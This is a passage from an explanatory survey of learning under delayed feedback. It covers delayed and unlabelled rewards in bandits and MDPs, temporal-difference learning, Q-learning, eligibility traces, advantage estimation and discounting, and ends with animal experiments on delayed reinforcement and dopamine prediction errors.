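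A designer often doesn't know whether the learner's rewards will be stochastic or adversarial. A 2025 algorithm by Schlisselberg and colleagues starts by treating them as stochastic and gradually rules out bad actions. It still tries the rejected actions occasionally, in case they improve, and switches to an adversarial method if the rewards stop looking stochastic. Its regret is close to the best possible in both cases.

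### When good and bad news travel at different speeds

The guarantees for stochastic problems assume that a report's delay doesn't depend on its content. If a shop takes longer to verify large purchases than small ones, this assumption fails, and the early reports make an advert look worse than it is.

Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, show that the harm from delay depends on how the learner generalizes. In a *linear bandit*, each action has m features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner estimates the weights, so a report on one action also helps it predict the rewards of others. If delays don't depend on rewards, the extra regret is proportional to the average delay of the slowest action, regardless of the number of features. If delays do depend on rewards, the unavoidable extra regret can be √m times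 larger. With 100 features and an average delay of 300, it can be on the order of 3,000 instead of 300. The √m factor doesn't appear in an ordinary bandit, where the learner estimates each action separately.

In network routing, the delay can itself be the loss to minimize, because the learner has to wait longer to find out how slow a slow route is. In an ordinary bandit problem, the extra regret is then proportional only to the delay of the best route, since the learner can stop waiting for the others once it has identified the best one. In a linear bandit, the extra regret can be on the order of the longest possible delay, even when the best route has no delay.

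### Reports without labels

So far, every report has included the action that earned the reward. Suppose instead that the company sees only the total number of sales each day, and some of today's sales come from adverts it sent last week. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies the stochastic version of this problem. The learner can still get useful data by showing the same advert many times in a row. Some sales from the previous advert arrive early in the run, and some sales from the current advert arrive after the run ends, but on average this changes the run's total by no more than the mean delay. With a mean delay of 50 and a run of 5,000 customers, the average error this causes in the estimated sales rate is at most 50/5,000, or 0.01.

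The learner drops adverts that look clearly worse and compares the rest in longer runs. After a few rounds, the remaining adverts have similar sales rates, so the late sales arriving from earlier runs nearly balance those that arrive after the current run ends. If the learner knows the mean delay, or an upper limit on it, the extra regret is of nearly the same order as with labelled reports.

In their simulations, the two actions had success rates of 0.5 and 0.6. Over 250,000 rounds, the regret without labels settled at a constant multiple of the queue method's regret with labels, but that constant could be large. When the delays varied widely, one version of the algorithm ruled out the worse action only near the end.

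Labels matter more in adversarial problems. In *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback*, Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2021) let each action's loss (a negative reward) spread over the current round and the next d rounds. For example, an advert might bring a click today and a purchase next week. The learner sees only the combined loss in each round. An action's effects can last, but they only add to those of other actions, so no action changes the value of a later one and the learner still needs no foresight.

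Their algorithm repeats an action for at least 2d + 1 rounds and uses only the last d + 1, by which time the losses from earlier actions have run out. It ends each run at a random moment so that an opponent can't place the worst losses in the rounds it ignores. Its regret is of order √((d + 1)An), and no algorithm can do substantially better. For the 100 adverts above, this is about 173,000, compared with 27,300 for labelled reports. Without labels, the delay therefore multiplies the regret by the factor of 17.3 that labelled reports avoid. The algorithm also has to know d. The best guarantee that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues cite for an unknown d grows as n^(2/3) instead of √n.

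Kang and Kumar (2024), in *Is O(log N) practical?*, study what happens if the learner's model of the delays is slightly wrong when rewards arrive one at a time, without labels. They call an algorithm *consistent* if its regret grows more slowly than any power of n on every problem it might face. Under some technical assumptions, they prove that any error in the delay model, however small, can make consistency impossible. For example, if the error leads the learner to credit 1% of rewards to the wrong advert, the learner may never be able to tell apart two adverts whose sales rates differ by less than 0.01, because it repeats the same mistake however much data it gets.

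This is consistent with the result of Pike-Burke and colleagues. Their algorithm needs only an upper limit on the mean delay, but a model that is 99% right doesn't provide one. If the missing 1% of reports take 100,000 rounds each, they add 1,000 rounds to the mean.

Kang and Kumar's impossibility result has an exception. Without delays, the lowest regret a consistent algorithm can achieve usually grows in proportion to log n, because the algorithm has to keep trying actions that look worse. The multiplier on log n is called the *Graves–Lai constant*. It is zero if choosing the best action also yields enough information to rule out all the others, and total regret can then stay below a fixed limit. This doesn't happen with unrelated adverts, because showing one gives no information about the rest. But it can happen if sales depend on the customer's features through shared weights and customers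 are varied enough, because showing each customer the best advert for them can then reveal all the weights.

Kang and Kumar prove that the learner can keep its regret bounded without knowing anything about the delays if rewards are linear in this way and the constant is zero for every problem the learner might face. The result covers contextual bandits and a class of MDPs. An earlier version, *Near-Equivalence Between Bounded Regret and Delay Robustness in Interactive Decision Making* (2023), gives the algorithm. It acts on one hypothesis about the rewards and switches to another only if the other fits better by more than wrongly credited rewards could explain. The condition is demanding, so the result is more useful to a designer who can choose a suitable problem than to one who can't choose.

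### Late reports in a Markov decision process

In an MDP, a learner can see its current state at every step but receive its rewards several episodes late. It still has to plan ahead, but the delay again just means that it acts on old information for a while. Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2021) show in *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that, for a standard family of exploration algorithms, delay adds a term to regret that depends on the expected delay and the size of the problem. Here the delayed reports give each step's reward separately; a later section covers a single score for the whole trajectory.

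The adversarial case is again harder. Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, gave the first regret bounds for it. Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, have now reached the best possible dependence on the total delay D and on the numbers of states S, actions A and episodes K. Their regret is of order

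H^(5/2) √(SAK) + H³ √D

so only the powers of the horizon H leave room for improvement. Delay again adds a √D term, as it does in a bandit.

Kulkarni and colleagues also apply their treatment of delay to problems without delayed feedback. To improve its policy, a learner needs to know how often that policy visits each state. Past episodes give poor estimates because they came from older policies and the learner has already used them to choose the present one. Kulkarni and colleagues instead estimate the visits from *later* episodes, while the policy continues to change. They randomly discard some of the new trajectories so that the rest look as if the original policy had produced them. The estimate arrives late, and the algorithm handles it like any other late report. Earlier bounds grew in proportion to S, the number of states, while this one grows with √S. With 10,000 states, that factor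 is 100 times smaller, although a higher power of H offsets some of the improvement.

### Acting on an old view of the state

Seeing the state late is a different problem from receiving rewards late. Someone steering a vehicle over a slow link might see only where it was ten steps ago, and would have to work out where it is now from that old picture and the ten commands sent since. If only the rewards were late, the driver would still know where the vehicle is. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) notes that a constant delay in carrying out commands creates an equivalent problem.

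With a lag of Δ steps (here a number of steps, not a gap in reward), a designer can turn this back into an ordinary MDP by defining the state as

(sₜ₋Δ, aₜ₋Δ, …, aₜ₋₁)

which is the last state the learner saw and every action it has taken since. If there are S ordinary states and A actions, the number of these larger states is S × A^Δ. With 2 actions and a lag of 10 steps, it is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the original number, so 100 states become 102,400.

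A learner that treats all of these states as unrelated needs far more data, but the states share a simple structure. At each step, the list of pending actions moves along by one place, so the learner only has to learn how the original states follow one another. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2023) uses this structure to get a regret bound that grows with √(SA), where S and A are the numbers of original states and actions. The bound grows polynomially with the delay instead of exponentially.

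If the world has no randomness, the learner can eliminate all the extra states. On an open grid, "left, then up" and "up, then left" lead to the same square, so the learner can treat them as one case. In *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, Lee, Kim and Han (2026) merge all histories that imply the same current state, which leaves at most S states. In a random world, they merge histories that imply similar probabilities for the current state, which loses some accuracy. Their version for simulated robots did better than strong methods that keep the full list of actions, especially when the lag was long.

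These methods reduce the data that the learner needs, but they can't restore the information that the lag removes. Chen and colleagues measure regret against the best policy with the same lag, which may itself be poor. Suppose a light is red or green and changes colour with probability 0.1 at each step, and the learner gets a reward of 1 for correctly guessing its present colour. A learner that sees the light one step late can be right 90% of the time. With a lag of ten steps, it can be right only about 55% of the time, however much data it has. The loss can also be abrupt. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a short lag doesn't reduce the achievable reward, but a slightly longer one reduces it greatly.

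## How learners pass credit back to earlier actions

When only the report of a reward is late, the learner eventually receives a reward that measures what each action was worth. In an MDP, it may never receive one. In the two-state example, the reward for "invest" is 0 however long the learner waits, and the action's value comes from the reward of 5 that the learner can collect afterwards. The learner can score each action at the end of the episode, using the whole return that followed it, or straight away, using its current estimate of the next state's value.

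### The Bellman equation

Everything after the first reward in a return is itself the return from the next step, discounted once:

Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁

In the example, V(B) is 10p − 5 if the learner collects the 5 with probability p and otherwise chooses "waste", which loses 5. Working backwards to A, where "take" pays 1 and ends the episode, the action values are:

- Q(A, invest) = 0 + γV(B)
- Q(A, take) = 1, because nothing follows it

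If the learner invests with probability q, the value of A is the average of its two action values:

V(A) = qγV(B) + (1 − q)

To calculate V(A), we need only one fact about the future, which is V(B). It makes no difference whether B is worth 5 because of one payment or a hundred small ones. The same holds in any MDP, and the general statement is the *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

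V(s) = E[rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ = s]

The average covers the policy's choice of action and the state it leads to. There is one such equation for each state, and the policy's true values are the only numbers that satisfy all of them, as Sutton and Barto (2018) explain in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. For the best possible policy, the equation becomes

Q(s, a) = E[rₜ + γ × (the largest Q(sₜ₊₁, a′) over all actions a′) | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

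The largest action value in B is 5, so Q(A, invest) is 5γ.

A designer who knows all the rewards and transition probabilities can find the values without trial and error. The computer starts with arbitrary guesses and repeatedly replaces each state's value with the right-hand side of its equation. Pignatelli and colleagues note that each round reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size.

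### Temporal-difference learning

A learner that doesn't know the probabilities can treat each step it takes as a sample of the right-hand side. Sutton gave this method the name *temporal-difference (TD) learning* in 1988. After moving from sₜ to sₜ₊₁ and receiving rₜ, the learner makes the update

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α[rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

The *learning rate*, α, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how far the estimate moves towards its target, rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁). The quantity in square brackets is the *TD error*, δₜ, which is positive when the outcome is better than the learner expected. (A later section discusses evidence that some dopamine neurons signal a similar error.) The rule has the same form as the running average that a bandit learner keeps for each advert, except that the target includes an estimate of later reward. A fixed α gives recent experience more weight, which helps when the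 policy is changing.

Suppose the learner always invests and then collects, with α = 0.5, γ = 1 and both estimates starting at 0. The estimates after each episode are:

| Episode | V(A) | V(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4.375 |
| 4 | 3.4375 | 4.6875 |

In the first episode, the learner gets a reward of 0 for leaving A, and V(B) is also 0, so V(A) doesn't change. The learner then receives the reward of 5, and V(B) rises halfway to 5. In the second episode, the learner again gets 0 for leaving A, but V(B) is now 2.5, so V(A) rises to 1.25. V(B) now serves as the delayed part of the target for A. Researchers call this use of one estimate to improve another *bootstrapping*.

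*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, illustrates the method with a drive home from work. The driver leaves the office expecting a journey of 30 minutes. At the car, the driver sees rain and raises the estimate of the total to 40. The highway is clear, so the estimate falls to 35, but then a slow truck raises it to 40 again. On the driver's own street it becomes 43, which is correct. At the highway exit, the driver expected 15 more minutes but needed 23. A learner that waits for the outcome finds an error of 8 minutes and, with α = 0.5, raises its estimate for the exit by 4.

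A TD learner raises the estimate for the exit earlier and by less. Ten minutes after the exit, the driver is behind the truck and expects to need 10 more minutes. The target for the exit is 10 + 10 = 20 minutes, so the error is 5 and the estimate rises by 2.5. The other 3 minutes of the delay came later, and the TD learner assigns them to the stretch behind the truck. Over the whole journey, the TD errors are +10, −5, +5, +3 and 0, which add up to 13, the difference between the actual 43 minutes and the 30 that the driver first predicted. When γ = 1 and the estimates stay fixed during the episode, the TD errors always add up to the error in the first prediction.

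TD learning is especially useful when a new situation leads to a familiar one. If the driver moves to a new office but joins the highway at the same place, a TD learner can estimate the new journey time from a few trips to the highway and what it already knows about the rest of the drive. A learner that uses only complete journeys needs enough new trips to average out the variation in highway traffic again.

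### Q-learning

State values are enough to choose actions only if the learner knows where each action leads. *Q-learning*, which Watkins introduced in his 1989 thesis, estimates action values instead:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← Q(sₜ, aₜ) + α[rₜ + γ × (the largest Q(sₜ₊₁, a) over all actions a) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

The target uses the estimate for the action that looks best in the next state, whichever action the learner then takes. If the learner invests in A and then tries "waste" in B as an experiment, the loss lowers its estimate for wasting in B but not its estimate for investing in A.

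Q-learning can therefore make better use of old experience, gathered when the learner was acting poorly. An earlier section described a learner whose first 20 visits to B averaged 0, and which needed six more visits before a plain average of returns favoured investing. If a Q-learner with α = 0.5 and γ = 1 makes the same 20 visits, alternating between collecting and wasting, its estimate for investing passes 1 on the second visit and reaches 4.99 by the twentieth. A Q-learner's estimates converge to the action values of the best policy if it keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, keeps trying all of them and reduces α at a suitable rate.

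Sutton and Barto show a drawback of Q-learning using a grid with a cliff along one edge. Each step gives a reward of −1, and falling off gives −100 and returns the learner to the start. The learner picks a random action one time in ten. Q-learning estimates what each action would be worth if the learner had stopped exploring, so it finds the shortest route, right along the edge, and the random actions sometimes send the learner over. *Sarsa*, a similar method, bases its target on the action that the learner takes next, so its estimates take the exploration into account. It learns a longer route away from the edge and collects more reward per episode. If exploration gradually fades to nothing, both methods end up with the shortest route.

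Choosing the largest estimate also introduces a systematic error. If ten actions are all worth 0 and the learner's estimates scatter around 0, the largest estimate will usually be positive, and Q-learning passes this overestimate back to earlier states. In an example from Sutton and Barto, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0, while going left leads to a state with many actions, each of which gives an average reward of −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. At first, Q-learning goes left much more often than right, because some of those actions have given high rewards by chance. *Double Q-learning* largely removes the problem by keeping two sets of estimates from separate data, using one to pick the action and the other to estimate its value.

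### How fast credit travels

Each TD update moves information back by only one step. To see how much this slows learning, consider a chain of states in which every episode follows the same path and the only reward is a 1 on leaving the last state. Let γ = 1, let every estimate start at 0, and let the learner update the states in the order it visits them. Write Vₙ(d) for the estimate after n episodes of the state d steps before the reward, where d = 1 is the last state. When the learner updates the state at distance d, it hasn't yet reached the next state in this episode, so it uses that state's old estimate:

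Vₙ(d) = (1 − α)Vₙ₋₁(d) + αVₙ₋₁(d − 1), with V(0) fixed at 1

The same equation describes a biased coin that lands heads with probability α. There are two ways to have at least d heads after n tosses. Either the last toss was tails and there were already d heads, or it was heads and there were already at least d − 1. The starting values match too, so Vₙ(d) is exactly the probability of at least d heads in n tosses. With α = 0.1:

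| Steps before the reward | Estimate after 10 episodes | Estimate after 50 episodes | Episodes to reach half the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 17 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.57 | 47 |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.02 | 97 |

It takes about 7 episodes to learn half the value of the last state and about 100 to learn half the value of the state ten steps before the reward. Getting d heads from the coin takes d/α tosses on average, so the learning time grows roughly in proportion to the distance. This chain has no noise and every episode ends with the same reward, so the slowness comes entirely from passing estimates back one step at a time.

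Updating the states in reverse order after each episode gives the state at distance d the estimate it would have d − 1 episodes later under the forward order, so the state at distance 10 still needs 88 episodes instead of 97. With α = 1, the reverse order makes every estimate correct after one episode, while the forward order needs d episodes. But each update then replaces the old estimate with the latest target, which is a poor estimate when rewards or transitions are random.

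### Learning from whole returns

A *Monte Carlo* method waits until the episode ends and uses the actual return as the target:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α[Gₜ − V(sₜ)]

In the chain, every state has a target of 1 from the first episode, so all states reach half their true value after 7 episodes, whatever their distance from the reward. The target is also right on average, even when the learner's other estimates are poor. The disadvantage is that the return depends on every chance event between the action and the end of the episode.

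Suppose each of the H rewards in an episode contains independent noise with variance σ², and that replacing one action with another raises that action's own reward on average and changes nothing else. The return is the sum of these rewards, so its noise has variance Hσ². If the learner compares n episodes with each version of the action, the standard error of the difference between the average returns is √(2Hσ²/n). If it could compare the action's own rewards, the standard error would be √(2σ²/n). To get the same precision from returns, it needs H times as many episodes.

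For example, let Δ = 0.5 and σ = 1, and suppose we want the true difference to be twice the standard error. For the first action of a 100-step episode, the learner needs 32 episodes with each version if it uses the action's own reward, and 3,200 if it uses the return. For an action at step 90, it can ignore the earlier rewards, which the action can't have affected. That leaves 11 noisy rewards, so it needs 352 episodes with each version. Using the action's own reward works here only because the whole effect appears there, which isn't true of "invest".

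*Policy-gradient* methods use returns to improve the policy directly. The policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and the learner tries to change θ in the direction that raises the average return most quickly. That direction is the *gradient*, written ∇. It might seem that the learner would have to know how the world responds to its actions, but a short calculation (with γ = 1) shows that it doesn't:

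1. The average return, J, is the sum over all trajectories of the trajectory's probability, P, times its return, G₁.
2. By the rules of calculus, ∇P = P × ∇ log P, so ∇J is the average of G₁ × ∇ log P.
3. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's probabilities and the world's, so log P is a sum of their logarithms. The world's terms don't depend on θ, and their gradient is 0.
4. What remains is ∇J = E[G₁ × the sum over t of ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)].

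The learner can calculate everything inside the average from its own trajectories. An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so the learner can also replace G₁ with Gₜ, the return from that action onwards. This gives REINFORCE, an algorithm by Ronald Williams, which makes the following change for each action in the episode:

θ ← θ + αGₜ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Actions followed by a high return become more likely to recur in the same state. The learner credits each action in an episode with all the reward that came after it, and relies on averaging over many episodes to separate the useful actions from those that merely came before the reward.

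Subtracting a *baseline* from the return can remove a lot of the noise. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and one leads to a return of 101 and the other to 100. A single number θ controls the choice, and ∇ log π is +0.5 for the better action and −0.5 for the worse one. Before multiplying by α, REINFORCE pushes θ up by 50.5 or down by 50, depending on which action it took. The average push is 0.25 in favour of the better action, but each individual push is about 200 times that size. If the learner first subtracts a baseline of 100.5 from the return, the push is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 after the better action and (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 after the worse one, so the average stays the same and the noise is gone.

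Subtracting any baseline that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged, because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1. The usual baseline is the value of the state, so the learner multiplies ∇ log π by Gₜ − V(sₜ), a noisy estimate of the advantage. Even a perfect baseline can't remove the noise from chance events after the action. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the variance of the gradient estimate grows with the horizon, because the return mixes each action's effect with the effects of other actions.

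### Between one step and the whole episode

The TD target includes the randomness of only one step, but it is wrong on average whenever V(sₜ₊₁) is wrong. This systematic error is called *bias*, and the random scatter from episode to episode is called *variance*. More episodes average out the variance, but they remove the bias only if V becomes accurate, which may never happen when a neural network has to approximate the values of a huge number of states. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than variance because it can make a learner settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) note in *RUDDER* that delay worsens both the bias of TD learning and the variance of Monte Carlo learning. A later section describes their remedy.

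The learner doesn't have to choose between the two extremes. An *n-step return* uses n actual rewards and then an estimate:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

With n = 1, the n-step return is the TD target, and when n reaches the end of the episode, it is the Monte Carlo return. A larger n makes the return noisier but less dependent on V. The bias in any state is at most γⁿ times the largest error in V, so with γ = 0.9 and n = 10 it is at most 35% of that error. In the chain, 5-step returns carry credit back five states at a time. The update at distance 10 uses the estimate at distance 5, and the update at distance 5 uses the reward directly. The estimate at distance 10 therefore reaches half its true value after 17 episodes, instead of 97 with 1-step returns.

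Sutton and Barto tested different values of n on a row of 19 states. The learner starts in the middle, moves at random, and gets −1 at the left end or +1 at the right. Intermediate values of n gave the lowest error in the estimates over the first 10 episodes, across 100 repetitions of the experiment.

The learner can average all the n-step returns instead of picking one n. The *λ-return* gives the n-step return a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹, where λ is a number from 0 to 1, and any weight left over at the end of the episode goes to the full return. Setting λ = 0 gives the TD target, and λ = 1 gives the Monte Carlo return. On the 19-state task, intermediate values of λ again worked best, and they did slightly better than the best n-step method.

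As defined, the λ-return isn't available until the episode ends. *TD(λ)* approximates it during the episode by keeping an *eligibility trace* for each state, which records how recently and how often the learner has been there:

1. At every step, the learner multiplies all the traces by γλ.
2. It adds 1 to the trace of the state it is in.
3. It calculates the TD error, δₜ, as usual.
4. It changes the estimate for *every* state by α × δₜ × that state's trace.

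In the first episode of the chain, the TD error is 0 until the learner reaches the reward, when it becomes 1. With λ = 0.9, the trace of the state nine steps earlier has by then decayed to 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, so with α = 0.1 that state's value estimate rises to 0.039. Under one-step TD learning, the same estimate stays at 0 for the first nine episodes.

Cichosz reports that positive values of λ often make learning much faster, but a direct implementation must update every state at every step. He proposes cutting the λ-return off after a fixed number of steps. In his experiments, this kept most of the speed while using little more computation than one-step TD learning. He also cites a suggestion that a positive λ makes the learner less sensitive to incomplete state descriptions. For example, if the shopkeeper's records leave out how many days remain, the estimated value of tomorrow will be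 wrong, but the actual takings will still be right.

Policy-gradient learners can make the same compromise. An *actor–critic* method trains two things together: a policy (the "actor") and an estimate of V (the "critic"), which it uses to judge the policy's actions. If V is accurate, the TD error δₜ is on average equal to the advantage of the action. *Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE) adds up the TD errors from the action onwards, with weights that shrink at each step:

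Â(sₜ, aₜ) = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

In the two-state example, if the learner estimates V(A) = 1 and V(B) = 2, then invests and collects with γ = 1, the TD errors are 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 for investing and 5 − 2 = 3 for collecting. The estimated advantage of investing is therefore 1 + 3λ. With λ = 0, the advantage estimate is 1, which relies entirely on the learner's low estimate of V(B). With λ = 1, it is 4, the actual return minus V(A).

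To see the effect on noise, suppose that V is accurate and each reward again has independent noise of variance σ². The variance of the estimate is then σ² × (1 + (γλ)² + (γλ)⁴ + …). For the first action of a 1,000-step episode, this gives:

| γ | λ | Variance, in multiples of σ² | Source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.99 | 1 | 50 | Discounting of late effects |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 10 | Discounting, and some reliance on V |
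| 0.99 | 0 | 1 | Discounting, and heavy reliance on V |

Schulman and colleagues tested GAE on simulated robots. For a two-legged robot learning to walk, the best results came with γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. After the equivalent of 5.8 days of practice, the robot had a fast and stable gait. Relying on a single TD error (λ = 0) worked badly because it caused too much bias. But for a robot learning to stand up from the floor, λ = 0.96 was about as good as λ = 1, so the extra noise of full returns doesn't always hurt learning much.

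### What discounting does to learning

Lowering γ, like lowering λ, reduces noise but adds bias. The bias from γ, however, doesn't depend on how accurate V is. Even with perfect estimates, a learner with γ = 0.99 gives little weight to effects that appear several hundred steps later. Schulman and colleagues think this difference explains why the best γ in their experiments was higher than the best λ. They judged the robots by total undiscounted reward and used γ only to reduce noise. Jiang and colleagues similarly separated the discount factor used for planning from the one that defines success.

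Discounting also speeds up calculation when the designer knows all the probabilities. Each round of Bellman updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so 22 rounds are enough to cut it to a tenth when γ = 0.9, but guaranteeing the same reduction takes 230 rounds when γ = 0.99. A smaller γ gives a faster answer because it changes the problem to one with a shorter effective horizon.

Lowering the discount factor γ may change which policy is best. Suppose the learner can take a reward of 1 now or wait k steps for a reward of 5. Waiting is better when 5γᵏ is greater than 1. With γ = 0.99, the learner should wait for up to 160 steps, but with γ = 0.9 it should wait for no more than 15. If the 5 arrives after 50 steps, a learner with γ = 0.9 will take the 1, and more data will only make it more certain of that choice. A designer who lowers γ to speed up learning therefore has to know roughly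 how long the important effects take to appear.

Sometimes the designer wants discounting to change the policy. Sutton and Barto give an exercise in which a robot gets a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at every other step, with no discounting, and shows no improvement. Every escape has a return of 1, however long it takes, so a robot that eventually gets out by wandering at random already has the maximum return. With γ = 0.99, escaping on the tenth step has a return of 0.91 and escaping on the hundredth has a return of 0.37, so the robot can increase its return by escaping sooner.

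## How delay affects learning in animals

A rat that gets food half a minute after pressing a lever has a harder learning problem than a company that waits three weeks for labelled sales reports, because nothing about the food shows which action earned it. The rat has also sniffed, groomed and walked around in the meantime. Psychologists measure this difficulty by varying the time between a response and its reward. Longer delays produce less learning, a pattern they call the *delay-of-reinforcement gradient*.

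### Learning a response when food comes late

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether delaying a reward slows learning. Perin (1943), in *A Quantitative Investigation of the Delay-of-Reinforcement Gradient*, describes two in which it did not. Animals learned to dig through sawdust just as easily when they had to wait 30 seconds to eat, and a five-minute wait did not slow maze learning. In two other maze experiments, a one-minute wait slowed learning a great deal.

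The experiments differed in where the animals waited. In the first pair, they entered the feeding compartment immediately, but a perforated lid kept them from the food. In the second pair, the experimenters held them outside. Perin concluded that the compartment and the sight or smell of food had become rewarding in themselves, so the first animals got an immediate reward. Psychologists call this *secondary reinforcement*.

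Perin gave five groups of rats food 0, 2, 5, 10 or 30 seconds after a response and recorded how long they took to respond on each trial. Each group had 25 rats except the 30-second group, which had 16. Rats fed after 2 seconds responded faster with practice, but they improved more slowly than rats fed immediately and took longer to respond after 50 trials. Response times are an imperfect measure of learning, because a rat that knows what to do may still respond slowly if it cares less about late food.

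Grice (1948) had rats choose between a black and a white alley, which swapped sides unpredictably. The rats then waited in a grey section that looked the same whichever alley they had chosen. With a 5-second delay, they needed hundreds of trials to learn which colour led to food, and most of the rats with a 10-second delay had not learned after more than a thousand. Rats learned much faster when the food was in a box of the same colour as the correct alley, because they saw a colour already associated with food as soon as they chose correctly.

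Lattal and Gleeson (1990) showed that animals can still learn a new response without such help. Without prior training, rats learned to press a lever and pigeons learned to peck a key when food came 30 seconds later with no signal in between. Critchfield and colleagues (1993), in *Acquisition of a Spatially Defined Operant with Delayed Reinforcement*, also used a 30-second delay and found that a tone immediately after the response sped up learning but was not essential. These animals probably did better than Grice's partly because a lever stays in one place. A rat still near the lever when food arrives has a clue to what it did, whereas Grice's rats had nothing in front of them to show which colour they had picked.

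Cardinal and Cheung (2005), in *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*, gave rats two levers. One delivered a food pellet after 0, 10 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and the other did nothing. Longer delays slowed learning and lowered the final rate of pressing, but every group came to prefer the working lever. In some rats, the researchers also damaged the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain that receives dopamine. These rats learned as well as the others when food came immediately, but worse with a 10-second delay and worse still with 20. The damage also impaired rats that had already learned to press, again only when food was delayed. The core therefore seems to help rats cope with delay, and isn't necessary for learning from reward in general.

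Learning to avoid a taste is an exception to the usual delay gradient. Garcia (1981) describes experiments in which rats drank sweet water and later received a drug that made them sick. Delaying the drug by up to 30 minutes had little effect on how strongly the rats avoided the taste afterwards. The delay over which an animal can learn therefore depends on which events it has to associate.

All these experiments delay a single outcome. In another task, an action brings an immediate reward and also affects what the animal can do next, as in the shopkeeper's problem. The animal chooses between two options, A and B, that give the same food. Choosing A ends the trial, while choosing B leaves A available, so the animal can eat twice. Zentall and colleagues (2018) report that cleaner fish and parrots easily learn to choose B, but that pigeons, rats and several primate species do not. The researchers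 suggest that the species that fail choose impulsively because both options give food immediately, and that they don't connect the second reward with their choice. A myopic learner would fail in the same way, since the immediate rewards are equal.

### How cues bridge the gap

In a thesis on learning with delays, Barnes describes the traditional view that animals can associate only events that are close together in time. Researchers who held this view explained learning across a gap by a chain of intermediate events. Research on dopamine has since suggested how such a chain could work in the brain.

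Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release onto others, and it can strengthen the connections, or *synapses*, between the cortex and the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions. Tripp and Wickens (2024), in *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD*, explain that this strengthening requires three things to coincide: a signal from the cortex, firing by the receiving neuron in the striatum, and dopamine. The dopamine can arrive slightly late, because a recently active synapse can still be strengthened for a few seconds, but after that the dopamine doesn't change the synapse. This window is called the *synaptic eligibility trace* and is a biological counterpart of the trace in TD(λ).

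The effect of a reward on behaviour, however, takes tens of seconds of delay to fall by half. If, for illustration, a synaptic trace halved every 2 seconds and the behavioural effect every 20, then after 30 seconds 35% of the behavioural effect would remain, but only about 0.003% of the trace. The synapses that were active during a lever press could hardly respond to the dopamine released by the food.

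A cue that starts at the press and lasts until the food can bridge the difference in three steps:

1. The food triggers dopamine while the cue is still present, so the animal learns that the cue predicts food.
2. After repeated pairings, the cue itself triggers dopamine when it starts.
3. This dopamine arrives within a few seconds of the press, in time to strengthen the synapses that produced it.

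A cue that predicts a delayed reward works as an intermediate reward, much as the estimated value of the next state does in TD learning. Even when the experimenter provides no tone or light, the animal's own response or the wait itself can serve as a cue. Tripp and Wickens cite an experiment that removed this help by stimulating dopamine neurons directly instead of giving food, and a one-second delay was then enough to weaken learning.

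Tripp and Wickens also point to the spontaneously hypertensive rat, a strain used to study attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). These rats are unusually sensitive to delay, and cues that predict reward become less attractive to them than to other rats. Tripp and Wickens propose that both traits arise because the dopamine response doesn't move fully from the reward to the cue, so when the reward is late, the dopamine also comes too late to be useful.

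### Dopamine as a prediction error

In experiments by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, dopamine neurons in monkeys fired when the animals unexpectedly received juice or a piece of apple. When a light or sound regularly came before the reward, the neurons gradually responded more to the signal and less to the reward. This shift is the main evidence that dopamine carries a TD error, the gap between a learner's estimate and its updated target.

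A TD learner behaves the same way. Suppose a tone comes at unpredictable times and leads to a reward of 5, with no discounting. At first the tone has a value of 0, so the error is 0 at the tone and 5 at the reward. Once the tone's value reaches 5, the error is 5 when the tone starts, because its timing is unpredictable, and 5 − 5 = 0 when the reward arrives. If the reward does not arrive, the error is −5, and dopamine in trained animals also dips at that moment.

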